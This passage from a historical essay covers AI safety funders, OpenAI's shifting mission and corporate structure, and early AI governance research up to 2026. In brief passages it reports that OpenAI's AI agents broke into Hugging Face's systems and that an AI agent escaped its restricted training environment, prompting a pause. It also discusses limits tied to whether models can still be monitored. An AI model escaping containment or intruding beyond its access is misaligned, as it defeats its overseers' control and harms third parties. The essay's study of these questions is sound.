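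Critics of the grant also say it helped OpenAI speed up AI development. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history and analysis of the field's donors, credits Moskovitz with the usual reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant's main effect was to give the foundation a say in OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's funding record weakens this reply. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore about a fifth of the total. Still, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the grant could have mattered for two years at most. The evidence best fits a small effect on both OpenAI's speed and its safety.

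### Technical research, governance and field-building

Open Philanthropy had spent $330 million on the field by 2023, by Campos and Schiff's count. At first most of it went to technical research and to training researchers. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran the program, already distinguished "misalignment risks", which arise when AI systems don't reliably do what people want, from "strategic risks", which depend on how governments and other powerful groups react to advanced AI.

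The share of funding that goes to each kind of work depends heavily on how one classifies the grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts very little money for governance in 2018 and a steep rise by 2023. But in January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. That is more than the paper's governance totals for 2021, 2022 and 2023 combined, so its dataset must either omit the grant or put it in another category. If the grant counts as governance, funders began turning toward policy well before ChatGPT.

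Campos and Schiff date the main shift to 2023, when ChatGPT had drawn politicians' attention and funders rapidly increased their policy grants. Both dates can be right, because Open Philanthropy funded people who understood AI and national security early on, and funded far more advocacy once governments were ready to act.

Field-building money went to fellowships, conferences, online courses and support for independent researchers. One program, SERI MATS, paired newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. Donors had to fund training because no university offered a degree in the subject, and they often chose people without the usual credentials. Funders have more influence over a new field than an established one because they decide who can enter it.

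### The FTX Future Fund

For nine months in 2022, Open Philanthropy had a rival of similar ambition, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the fund in February. Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging twelve years earlier, ran it and planned to give away at least $100 million in a year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June, the fund had committed about $132 million to AI, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. It made decisions quickly and gave dozens of outsiders budgets to distribute as they saw fit.

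In September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. FTX collapsed two months later. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Recipients who had already been paid worried that FTX's creditors would demand the money back.

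FTX's collapse left many people short of money but did not obviously change the field's direction, which suggests that funding alone doesn't determine missions. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, gave up a $1.25 million grant, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It kept working on alignment theory and on tests of dangerous abilities in language models. Governance grants across the field also kept rising in 2023.

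The Future Fund lasted about nine months, which may be too short for a donor to reshape a grantee's goals. The organizations that survived its collapse then depended more on Open Philanthropy. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, several times what the Future Fund had committed in grants to all its causes by June 2022.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn was the other large donor. Since 2019 he has distributed much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several people to evaluate applicants separately. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. A program then simulates each evaluator handing out a budget in small steps, always to the applicant for whom that evaluator values the next dollar most. Donors see the results and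 decide how much of their money each evaluator should control.

Under this system a group can get money because one evaluator strongly believes in it, even if the others disagree. A committee that needed a consensus would probably turn down more of the unusual projects. In 2023 Tallinn published a list of policies he himself wanted to support, including certification for data centers, limits on the size of training runs and a worldwide off-switch for AI. The fund distributed about $34 million in 2025, most of it for work on AI.

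### New names and new priorities in 2025

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, and the change was mainly in whose money it hopes to direct. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the mission and values stayed the same, and that the name reflects its work with many donors. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organization in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. The organization also turned its program areas into funds that outside donors can pay into, and had built a team of ten to advise them (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

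The announcement also says that Open Philanthropy "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" in 2015. This overstates its role. MIRI was already 15 years old, and Open Philanthropy's first large grant in the area was a much smaller addition to Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute.

Coefficient Giving's AI program is now the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists its three areas as technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building (another name for field-building). These are close to Karnofsky's categories from 2016, but the scale and urgency have changed. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, the most in its history. In 2016 Karnofsky thought transformative AI might well be more than a century away. In 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for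 people to start new organizations, and its *Project Tailwind* tells them that "the world is not ready for transformative AI".

AI is also changing the foundation's other work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a 2026 funding call under which the foundation planned to spend $10–30 million on global health "in an era of transformative AI". The money was for policy, research and field-building, with particular attention to poorer countries, not for inventing medical AI tools.

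80,000 Hours changed more sharply in April 2025, when it decided to put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It had previously advised people on many problems, including pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming, and it kept its older material online. Its leaders thought AGI might arrive by 2030, so a student who spent five years preparing for a career might start too late. Readers who had come for advice on other causes objected that the charity was giving up its breadth and risking its reputation on one forecast.

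The decision matched the priorities of the charity's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't show the donor caused it. The charity's chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had once been an assistant director at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was interested in AI independently of any donor. Other funders in the movement have since narrowed their work in the same way. EA Funds, which pools donations from individuals, is starting a Transformative AI Fund that for now will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where AI is involved.

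### Money from the AI companies

In 2026, AI companies became the field's most important potential donors. Anthropic went public on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (KQED, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). It has pledged 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their stakes. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a holding worth about $130 billion in October (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

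Little of this money is promised to AI safety. Anthropic named addressing AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for its fund and said that its own safety research would continue inside the company. It also ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving, so groups that campaign for laws to restrict AI can expect little from it. Employees and founders can give their own money more freely.

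Independent critics of AI companies will find it harder to avoid money that came from those companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The organization also has its own AI investments and has promised future shares from them to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

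A donor whose fortune depends on AI companies might hesitate to fund a campaign to stop them, even without meaning to. The donations could also vanish if the companies' value fell. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked grantmakers how likely the leading labs were to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an AI-generated estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Another thought such a loss might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

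### Do the funders set the field's goals?

In their chapter, Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can count the extinctions a grant prevented, whereas an environmental charity can measure how clean a river is. Donors therefore rely on their beliefs about where AI is going and whom to trust, and they fund people who share those beliefs. Campos and Schiff say that around 2015 influence passed from MIRI's circle to Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano, who thought alignment was more manageable and expected AI to improve gradually. A funder with this outlook will support experiments on current systems and close relations with AI companies. The chapter is less reliable on dates, and puts both Bostrom's institute and his book too early.

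In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues found that the forums, forecasts, papers and prizes that hold the community together also produce its knowledge, so recruitment and research reinforce each other. Someone might learn about AI risk on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, enter a prize competition and then write papers that bring in new recruits. The same few donors paid for many of these activities. This explains how a view can spread without donors telling anyone to hold it. But the study covers one community's public culture, so it can't show what would have happened with different donors.

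Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a much more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres treat as one family of ideas. They trace the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement. They say talk of "safe AGI" helps companies concentrate power and escape responsibility for present harms. They also argue on engineering grounds that testers can properly check a system built for a defined task but not one that is supposed to do everything.

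The engineering argument is the most persuasive part, and people inside the movement had made a version of it, as when Yudkowsky told Karnofsky and Amodei in 2013 that testing couldn't prove a superintelligence safe. The historical argument shows that these movements shared members and ideas, which Campos and Schiff also find. But a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and members of these movements now disagree on the question that matters most to Gebru and Torres. Some run AGI companies, while others want governments to shut down those companies' projects. Critics of effective altruism also disagree about what is wrong with it. Olson reports that people around the Trump White House attack it for caring about animals and future people, and that a former official there circulated a guest post on charity that Amodei had written for GiveWell in 2010.

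The ideas also came before the money. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tallinn had argued for their ideas for years before Karnofsky agreed with them, and his grants then helped some versions grow faster than others. Donors can withdraw support too. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller causes, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, lost its largest source of money. Lightcone appealed to its readers and kept the site open.

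Lightcone had also changed course for its own reasons. According to Campos and Schiff, it shut down one of its main programs in 2023 because its leaders could no longer tell whether the program was reducing the danger from AI or helping to speed up AI. MIRI went further by giving up most of its research and campaigning for a halt to AI development. It could afford to do so without first persuading Open Philanthropy because an anonymous donor had given it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million in 2021. It held no public fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

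## 2015–2026: OpenAI's changing mission statement

When Open Philanthropy made its grant in 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory that described itself in its tax filings as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It kept that phrase through the filing for 2023, although by then Microsoft had invested billions of dollars for a share of future profits. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission to one sentence, which mentions neither money nor safety.

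OpenAI began in December 2015 with a theory of change based on open research. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach. It wanted a leading research institution to be ready, when that happened, to put "a good outcome for all" above its own interests. Donors would fund the work, so the researchers wouldn't need to make products to sell. They would publish papers and code, and OpenAI would share any patents, so that many people, not just one company, would have AI.

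The statement originally said that AI should be shared only as widely as was safe. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy of the press release that the Future of Life Institute published the same day, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), has the same wording. The phrase on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible", without "safely".

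### Six versions in nine tax returns

In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024. Apart from minor rewording in 2020, they changed as follows.

| Tax years | Aim | Safety | Financial return | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained" by a need for it | Share plans and capabilities openly; distribute benefits widely and evenly |
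| 2018–2020 | Same | Same | Same | Openness removed; wide distribution kept |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same | Same |
| 2022–2023 | Same | Adds that the AI "safely benefits humanity" | Same | Same |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only "all of humanity" |

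The 2021 mission statement changed OpenAI's role the most. OpenAI had previously promised to help the world build safe AI, but now it promised to build and release the AI itself. The Singularity Institute had earlier made the opposite change, from building an AI to producing theory that others might use.

The word "safely" appears only in the missions in OpenAI's returns for 2022 and 2023, though all the earlier ones mention "safe AI technology". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote incorrectly that the word had been in every return before it was dropped. The returns also contain six versions of the mission, which makes five changes, not six.

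OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, contains the longer mission statement. The 2024 return contains the new wording. Altman signed it in November 2025, the month after OpenAI finished turning its business into a more ordinary company, so the new wording dates from the restructuring even though the form covers an earlier year.

OpenAI had already used this sentence as its mission in the Charter it published in 2018, so for six years it had one mission on its website and another on its tax returns, much as the Singularity Institute had in 2011 and 2012. The phrase about financial return had been out of date since 2019, when OpenAI first took on investors who expected a profit.

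The tax returns cover only OpenAI's nonprofit, so they can't show how OpenAI as a whole divides its resources between safety and products. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants to other organizations. The researchers and computers belonged to the business that the nonprofit controlled.

### From open research to leading at the frontier

In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said it would try to build AGI directly, but would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so safely. It now argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough.

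Openness suited this plan less well. OpenAI still published most of its research in 2018, but it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It dropped the promise of openness from its tax return for that year. A laboratory that wants to stay ahead also has a commercial reason to keep its methods private, so safety probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason, but it made the safety argument before it had any outside investors.

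OpenAI recognized in its Charter that a laboratory trying to lead could start a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This promise is among the most unusual any AI company has made, because it would require OpenAI to stop competing just when winning mattered most. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI. Even if two laboratories made the same promise, each could consider the other too reckless to help, and both could keep competing without breaking it.

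### A company with a limit on profits

Staying at the frontier cost far more than donors were giving. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that March. It explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars. It wanted to raise that money from investors without letting them take over the mission.

OpenAI's solution was to cap investors' profits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own limits, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

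The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their money.

OpenAI described this as a change to its structure, not its work. It had about 100 employees in capabilities, safety and policy, and said it would concentrate entirely on developing technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to create safe AGI first and only then work out how to make a return. OpenAI kept its mission after taking on investors, but it abandoned the plan to sell nothing the following year, when it began selling access to GPT-3.

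### Releasing AI gradually

By 2023 OpenAI had a reason to think that selling AI would help make it safe. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published about three months after ChatGPT, argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. OpenAI would release a series of increasingly powerful systems, find out what went wrong, and use the lessons to make the next system safer. Meanwhile people would get used to the technology and governments would have time to regulate it. OpenAI hoped this would give humanity more than one chance to get a powerful AI right.

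OpenAI dates this idea to its experience with GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could rehearse for the moment only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI came to believe that AI would improve continuously, so each system would offer useful practice for the next.

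The argument depends on later systems behaving enough like earlier ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI had already changed abruptly several times, and that more capable systems might reverse current trends in behavior. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI was assuming AI could remain a "mere tool" that people direct, an assumption close to the one Yudkowsky had disputed with Karnofsky in 2012.

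Gradual release was also very good for business. The reasoning behind it may still be sincere, but releasing products is poor evidence that OpenAI follows the theory, because a company with no interest in safety would release them too. Better evidence would be a decision to hold back a release despite the lost business. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release, including "accelerating an unsafe race", began to outweigh the benefits.

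It also listed three protections against the temptation to take such risks for money: the cap on profits, the nonprofit's power to override the business, and the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had abolished the cap and changed how the nonprofit's control worked, and Altman had left the promise out of a new statement of principles.

### The Superalignment team and its computers

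In July 2023, OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer a superintelligence or stop one from going rogue, and set up a team called Superalignment to work out how. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. OpenAI made its most measurable promise about safety when it said the work would get 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years.

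People at OpenAI disagreed about what this promise meant. According to Quartz, one person said that the company had never settled whether the team would get 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total supply later grew tenfold, even 20 percent of the original amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

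OpenAI seems to have fallen short on either reading. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources were anonymous, but Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Fortune reported that at least eight more researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left by August.

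Throughout this period, OpenAI's tax returns contained their strongest safety wording. Altman signed the 2023 return, which stated a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", six months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

Within weeks of dissolving the team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that Altman would lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Zico Kolter, an outside director, later became its chair. The committee spent 90 days on recommendations about matters such as security and independent oversight, and OpenAI adopted them. The committee reviewed models before release but didn't do the research needed to control a superintelligence, so it did not replace the dissolved team.

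OpenAI continued that kind of research elsewhere in the company. In 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. It has also used AI to write critiques that help people spot errors in other models' work. OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI institute created to fund independent researchers.

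By September 2026, OpenAI was saying that it had strengthened its monitoring and isolated its models more securely during development. That month it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its restricted training environment. OpenAI's 2023 plan called for sacrifices of this kind, but the escape also showed that the company's safeguards had failed.

### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

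OpenAI gave up its 2019 structure because it needed money. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business with no limit on profits. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, describes what followed in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, agreed to a new structure in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders, but they decide how much weight to give each.

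The Foundation owns 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft owns 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation's stake determines its share of the company's value, but control depends mainly on who chooses the directors, and the Foundation's board appoints every director of the Group. Ebrahim and Gioino confuse ownership with control when they conclude that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

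Under the agreement, the Foundation's safety committee can also require measures that may include stopping a product's release. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and not the company's finances.

Ebrahim's stronger argument is that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they largely supervise themselves. Formal control also has limits. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but had to take him back within days. Ebrahim prefers the model of *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, which the nonprofit Lenfest Institute owns, or the 1992 conversion of the health insurer Health Net, when regulators required the company to transfer 80 percent of its shares to a separate foundation.

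The Foundation clearly gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, and the nonprofit would have owned the excess. Now the other shareholders have a claim to most of it. OpenAI has promised the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which narrows the difference. The Foundation is better off if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because its large stake covers all of the company's value, not just the excess above the caps. But the caps were meant for the case in which AGI made a few people enormously rich, and the new arrangement does least to spread the benefits in that case.

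### Does it matter that "safely" has gone?

Ebrahim argues that the shorter mission makes both boards harder to hold to account. A charity's stated mission gives regulators and the public something to compare its conduct with, and Willison notes that the IRS can use it to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption. If the mission doesn't mention safety, directors who neglect safety can more easily say they are still pursuing the mission. Ebrahim sees the change as a signal that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of the safety of its products.

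OpenAI had already explained the change when it announced the restructuring. Gioino reports that the company said it had rephrased its mission and would pursue it mainly by trying to "build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world", a phrase taken word for word from its 2019 announcement of OpenAI LP. The company concluded that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity.

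The new mission in OpenAI's 2024 tax return had been its public mission since 2018, so OpenAI did not suddenly abandon safety by copying it onto the form. A few lines below the mission, OpenAI also describes its work as building AI that "safely benefits humanity" and lists its alignment research.

But OpenAI's answer doesn't address accountability. "Benefiting humanity" is so broad that the company could use it to defend almost any decision, including releasing a dangerous model because of the good it might do. The earlier wording at least made safety a separate requirement. The agreement with the attorneys general partly makes up for this loss, because its safety terms are more specific than anything in the old mission. The agreement will work only if the directors use their powers and the attorneys general insist that they do.

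The broken promise to the Superalignment team and the condition that investors attached to their money in 2024 are both better evidence for Ebrahim's worry than the missing word. OpenAI has since also closed its "mission alignment" team, according to a report in the newsletter *Platformer* that Ebrahim cites.

### From stepping aside to shared limits

OpenAI revised its principles again in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission and said the company's goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI would do this by building data centers and selling cheap, easy-to-use products, whereas in 2015 it had wanted to spread AI by publishing research.

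Altman also extended the theory of gradual release. He argued that no laboratory could make AI safe on its own, so society would have to build defenses as each new ability appeared. If AI made it easier to design a new disease, for instance, people would need protections that worked against any pathogen. He called this approach "resilience" and said technical alignment was still necessary.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed that Altman did not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer rival. Altman wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI now expects others to take part in a stop that the Charter might have required it to make alone.

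Within months, OpenAI's leaders were asking for that kind of cooperation. In an essay on September 6, days after OpenAI released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

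On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they and Sutskever had argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult and might require worldwide surveillance. Altman and Brockman still want to build it, but they now accept that there are conditions under which nobody should.

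They proposed two principles, quoted in Downes's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that a laboratory should have to show its safeguards are good enough before it passes each successive threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

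To measure progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability of the actual next word))

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. In practice, models predict fragments of words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

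Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and laboratories could compare their scores if they agreed on secret test passages. But it is an odd way to measure AI against people, because language models became better than people at guessing the next word years ago. It also doesn't measure control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor, so the laboratories would need a separate test for that. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but criticized the measure.

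OpenAI says the rules must apply to everyone so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The argument is reasonable, and the escape that led to the pause was new evidence about the danger. Shared limits would also hold back OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI would sacrifice less under this proposal than under the promise in its Charter.

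Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That reading of the principles is too harsh, because a requirement to prove safety could stop a laboratory for years. But until someone sets a threshold and can enforce it, each laboratory will decide for itself when to stop.

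## 2016–2026: Governance becomes a research goal

When OpenAI's leaders asked in 2026 for limits that would bind every laboratory, they were describing a problem that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, had been studying for ten years. Dafoe had previously studied the causes of war and followed AI out of interest. He used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines couldn't beat the best human players at the board game Go, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo did so in 2016. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that he had planned to work on AI once he had tenure, but then contacted Nick Bostrom at Oxford instead of waiting.

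In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe discussed the optimistic conjecture that aligning an AI with human values might not be very hard, as long as its developers can test the finished system thoroughly, as drug companies test a drug. In that case, safety depends on whether developers have the time and the incentive to run the tests. Suppose the tests take six months and a rival is two months behind. A laboratory that tests will lose its lead, and if the rival doesn't test, the world gets an untested system anyway. A better test wouldn't help unless it was much faster or something made both laboratories use it.

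Earlier theories of change mostly did not address how to persuade AI developers to adopt safe designs. Yudkowsky expected a project much like his own to build the first superintelligence, so its developers would not need persuading. Once several companies were competing, someone had to work out why any of them would adopt a safe design that was slower or more expensive.

### Dafoe's research agenda

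In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) defined the new field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". Governance dealt with the institutions around the people building AI, while AI safety dealt with how they build it. Dafoe asked readers to imagine a laboratory that realizes a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. The field's task was to work out in advance what that laboratory, its rivals and their governments should do.

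Dafoe divided AI governance research into three parts and compared them to planning a city. The "technical landscape", like the price and strength of steel, covers what AI will be able to do, how soon, and what making it safe will require. "AI politics" covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they might harm one another in pursuing it, as developers and residents might. "Ideal governance", like the city's master plan, covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate and the values those institutions should serve.

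Dafoe thought modest effort would be enough if preventing a catastrophe added 1 to 10 percent to the cost of a system. If it adds 10 to 100 percent, the outcome depends on incentives, and companies might behave well only after a few accidents have led to lawsuits and regulation. Relying on accidents to change behavior works only if the early ones are small enough to recover from. If safety more than doubles the cost, ordinary regulation probably won't be enough.

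Dafoe thought it plausible that a race is most dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, because a large lead leaves time for caution. But he treated this as an open question and cited an economic model in which competitors try hardest when they are far apart. He also warned that talk of an arms race can help start one, since a country may react to what it thinks its rival believes. Newspapers around the world had quoted Vladimir Putin as saying that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, a remark he made while talking to Russian students about their science projects.

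Dafoe wrote that the right institutions could greatly reduce the risks and "plausibly" eliminate them, and that without such institutions, perhaps only a technical miracle would be enough. The second claim follows from his argument about incentives, but the first needs more support, because institutions can give researchers time or forbid a dangerous project but can't provide an alignment method that nobody has found.

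### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Dafoe started a research group at Yale in 2016 and another at Bostrom's institute in 2017. The two groups became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded within the institute in 2018, according to GovAI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) lists Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among the centre's funders.

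GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Oxford had frozen hiring at Bostrom's institute the year before, which would have been reason enough to leave, but GovAI said the more immediate cause was that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job and the university wouldn't let him hold both posts. Ben Garfinkel took over as acting director. By the time Dafoe, GovAI's founder, spoke to 80,000 Hours again, he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the leading competitors in the kind of race GovAI studied how to prevent.

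The move fits Dafoe's theory of change. He expected detailed plans written years ahead to fail. He guessed that about 80 percent of the value of governance research came from things other than its findings, such as trained experts whom powerful people would trust in a crisis. The theory is hard to test, and its clearest trial so far went badly. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the five members of the advisory board that GovAI announced in 2021, were among the OpenAI directors who tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023.

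GovAI's stated purpose has become more practical. In 2024 it was to "help institutions make better AI governance decisions", according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). In the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel describes it as helping decision-makers to "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". Dafoe's 2018 wording was similar but referred to humanity instead of decision-makers.

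### A think tank built on national security

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI, investigated the grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), the foundation thought American security officials cared too much about having better technology than other countries. It believed that technological superiority doesn't prevent accidents, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. The foundation wanted officials to hear this from people they already respected.

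CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he treated AI as a national security issue and said the main worry about existing systems was how easily they broke or could be fooled. He didn't expect them to lead to Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. CSET would begin by comparing countries' AI capabilities, studying the movement of skilled workers and knowledge, and asking how AI would affect other strategic technologies.

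Open Philanthropy's main reservations were that CSET might attract regulation too early and that the foundation would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny went to the White House in March 2021. That August the foundation granted CSET another $38.9 million, and CSET said its total funding had passed $100 million.

CSET has barely changed its purpose. It now says it gives decision-makers "data-driven analysis on the security implications of emerging technologies". But much of its recent work would help a government that wants superiority. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Toner, now interim executive director, describes a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded. CSET also held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

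Accurate information can calm a race if each side has overestimated the other's progress. It can also intensify one, as Bostrom and his colleagues found when they modeled competing AI teams. CSET has kept some of its original concern with accidents. In 2025 it held a workshop on AI that automates AI research, and it plans more work on the most advanced systems. But CSET also advises security officials and has to answer their questions, many of which are about China.

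### From theories of races to tools

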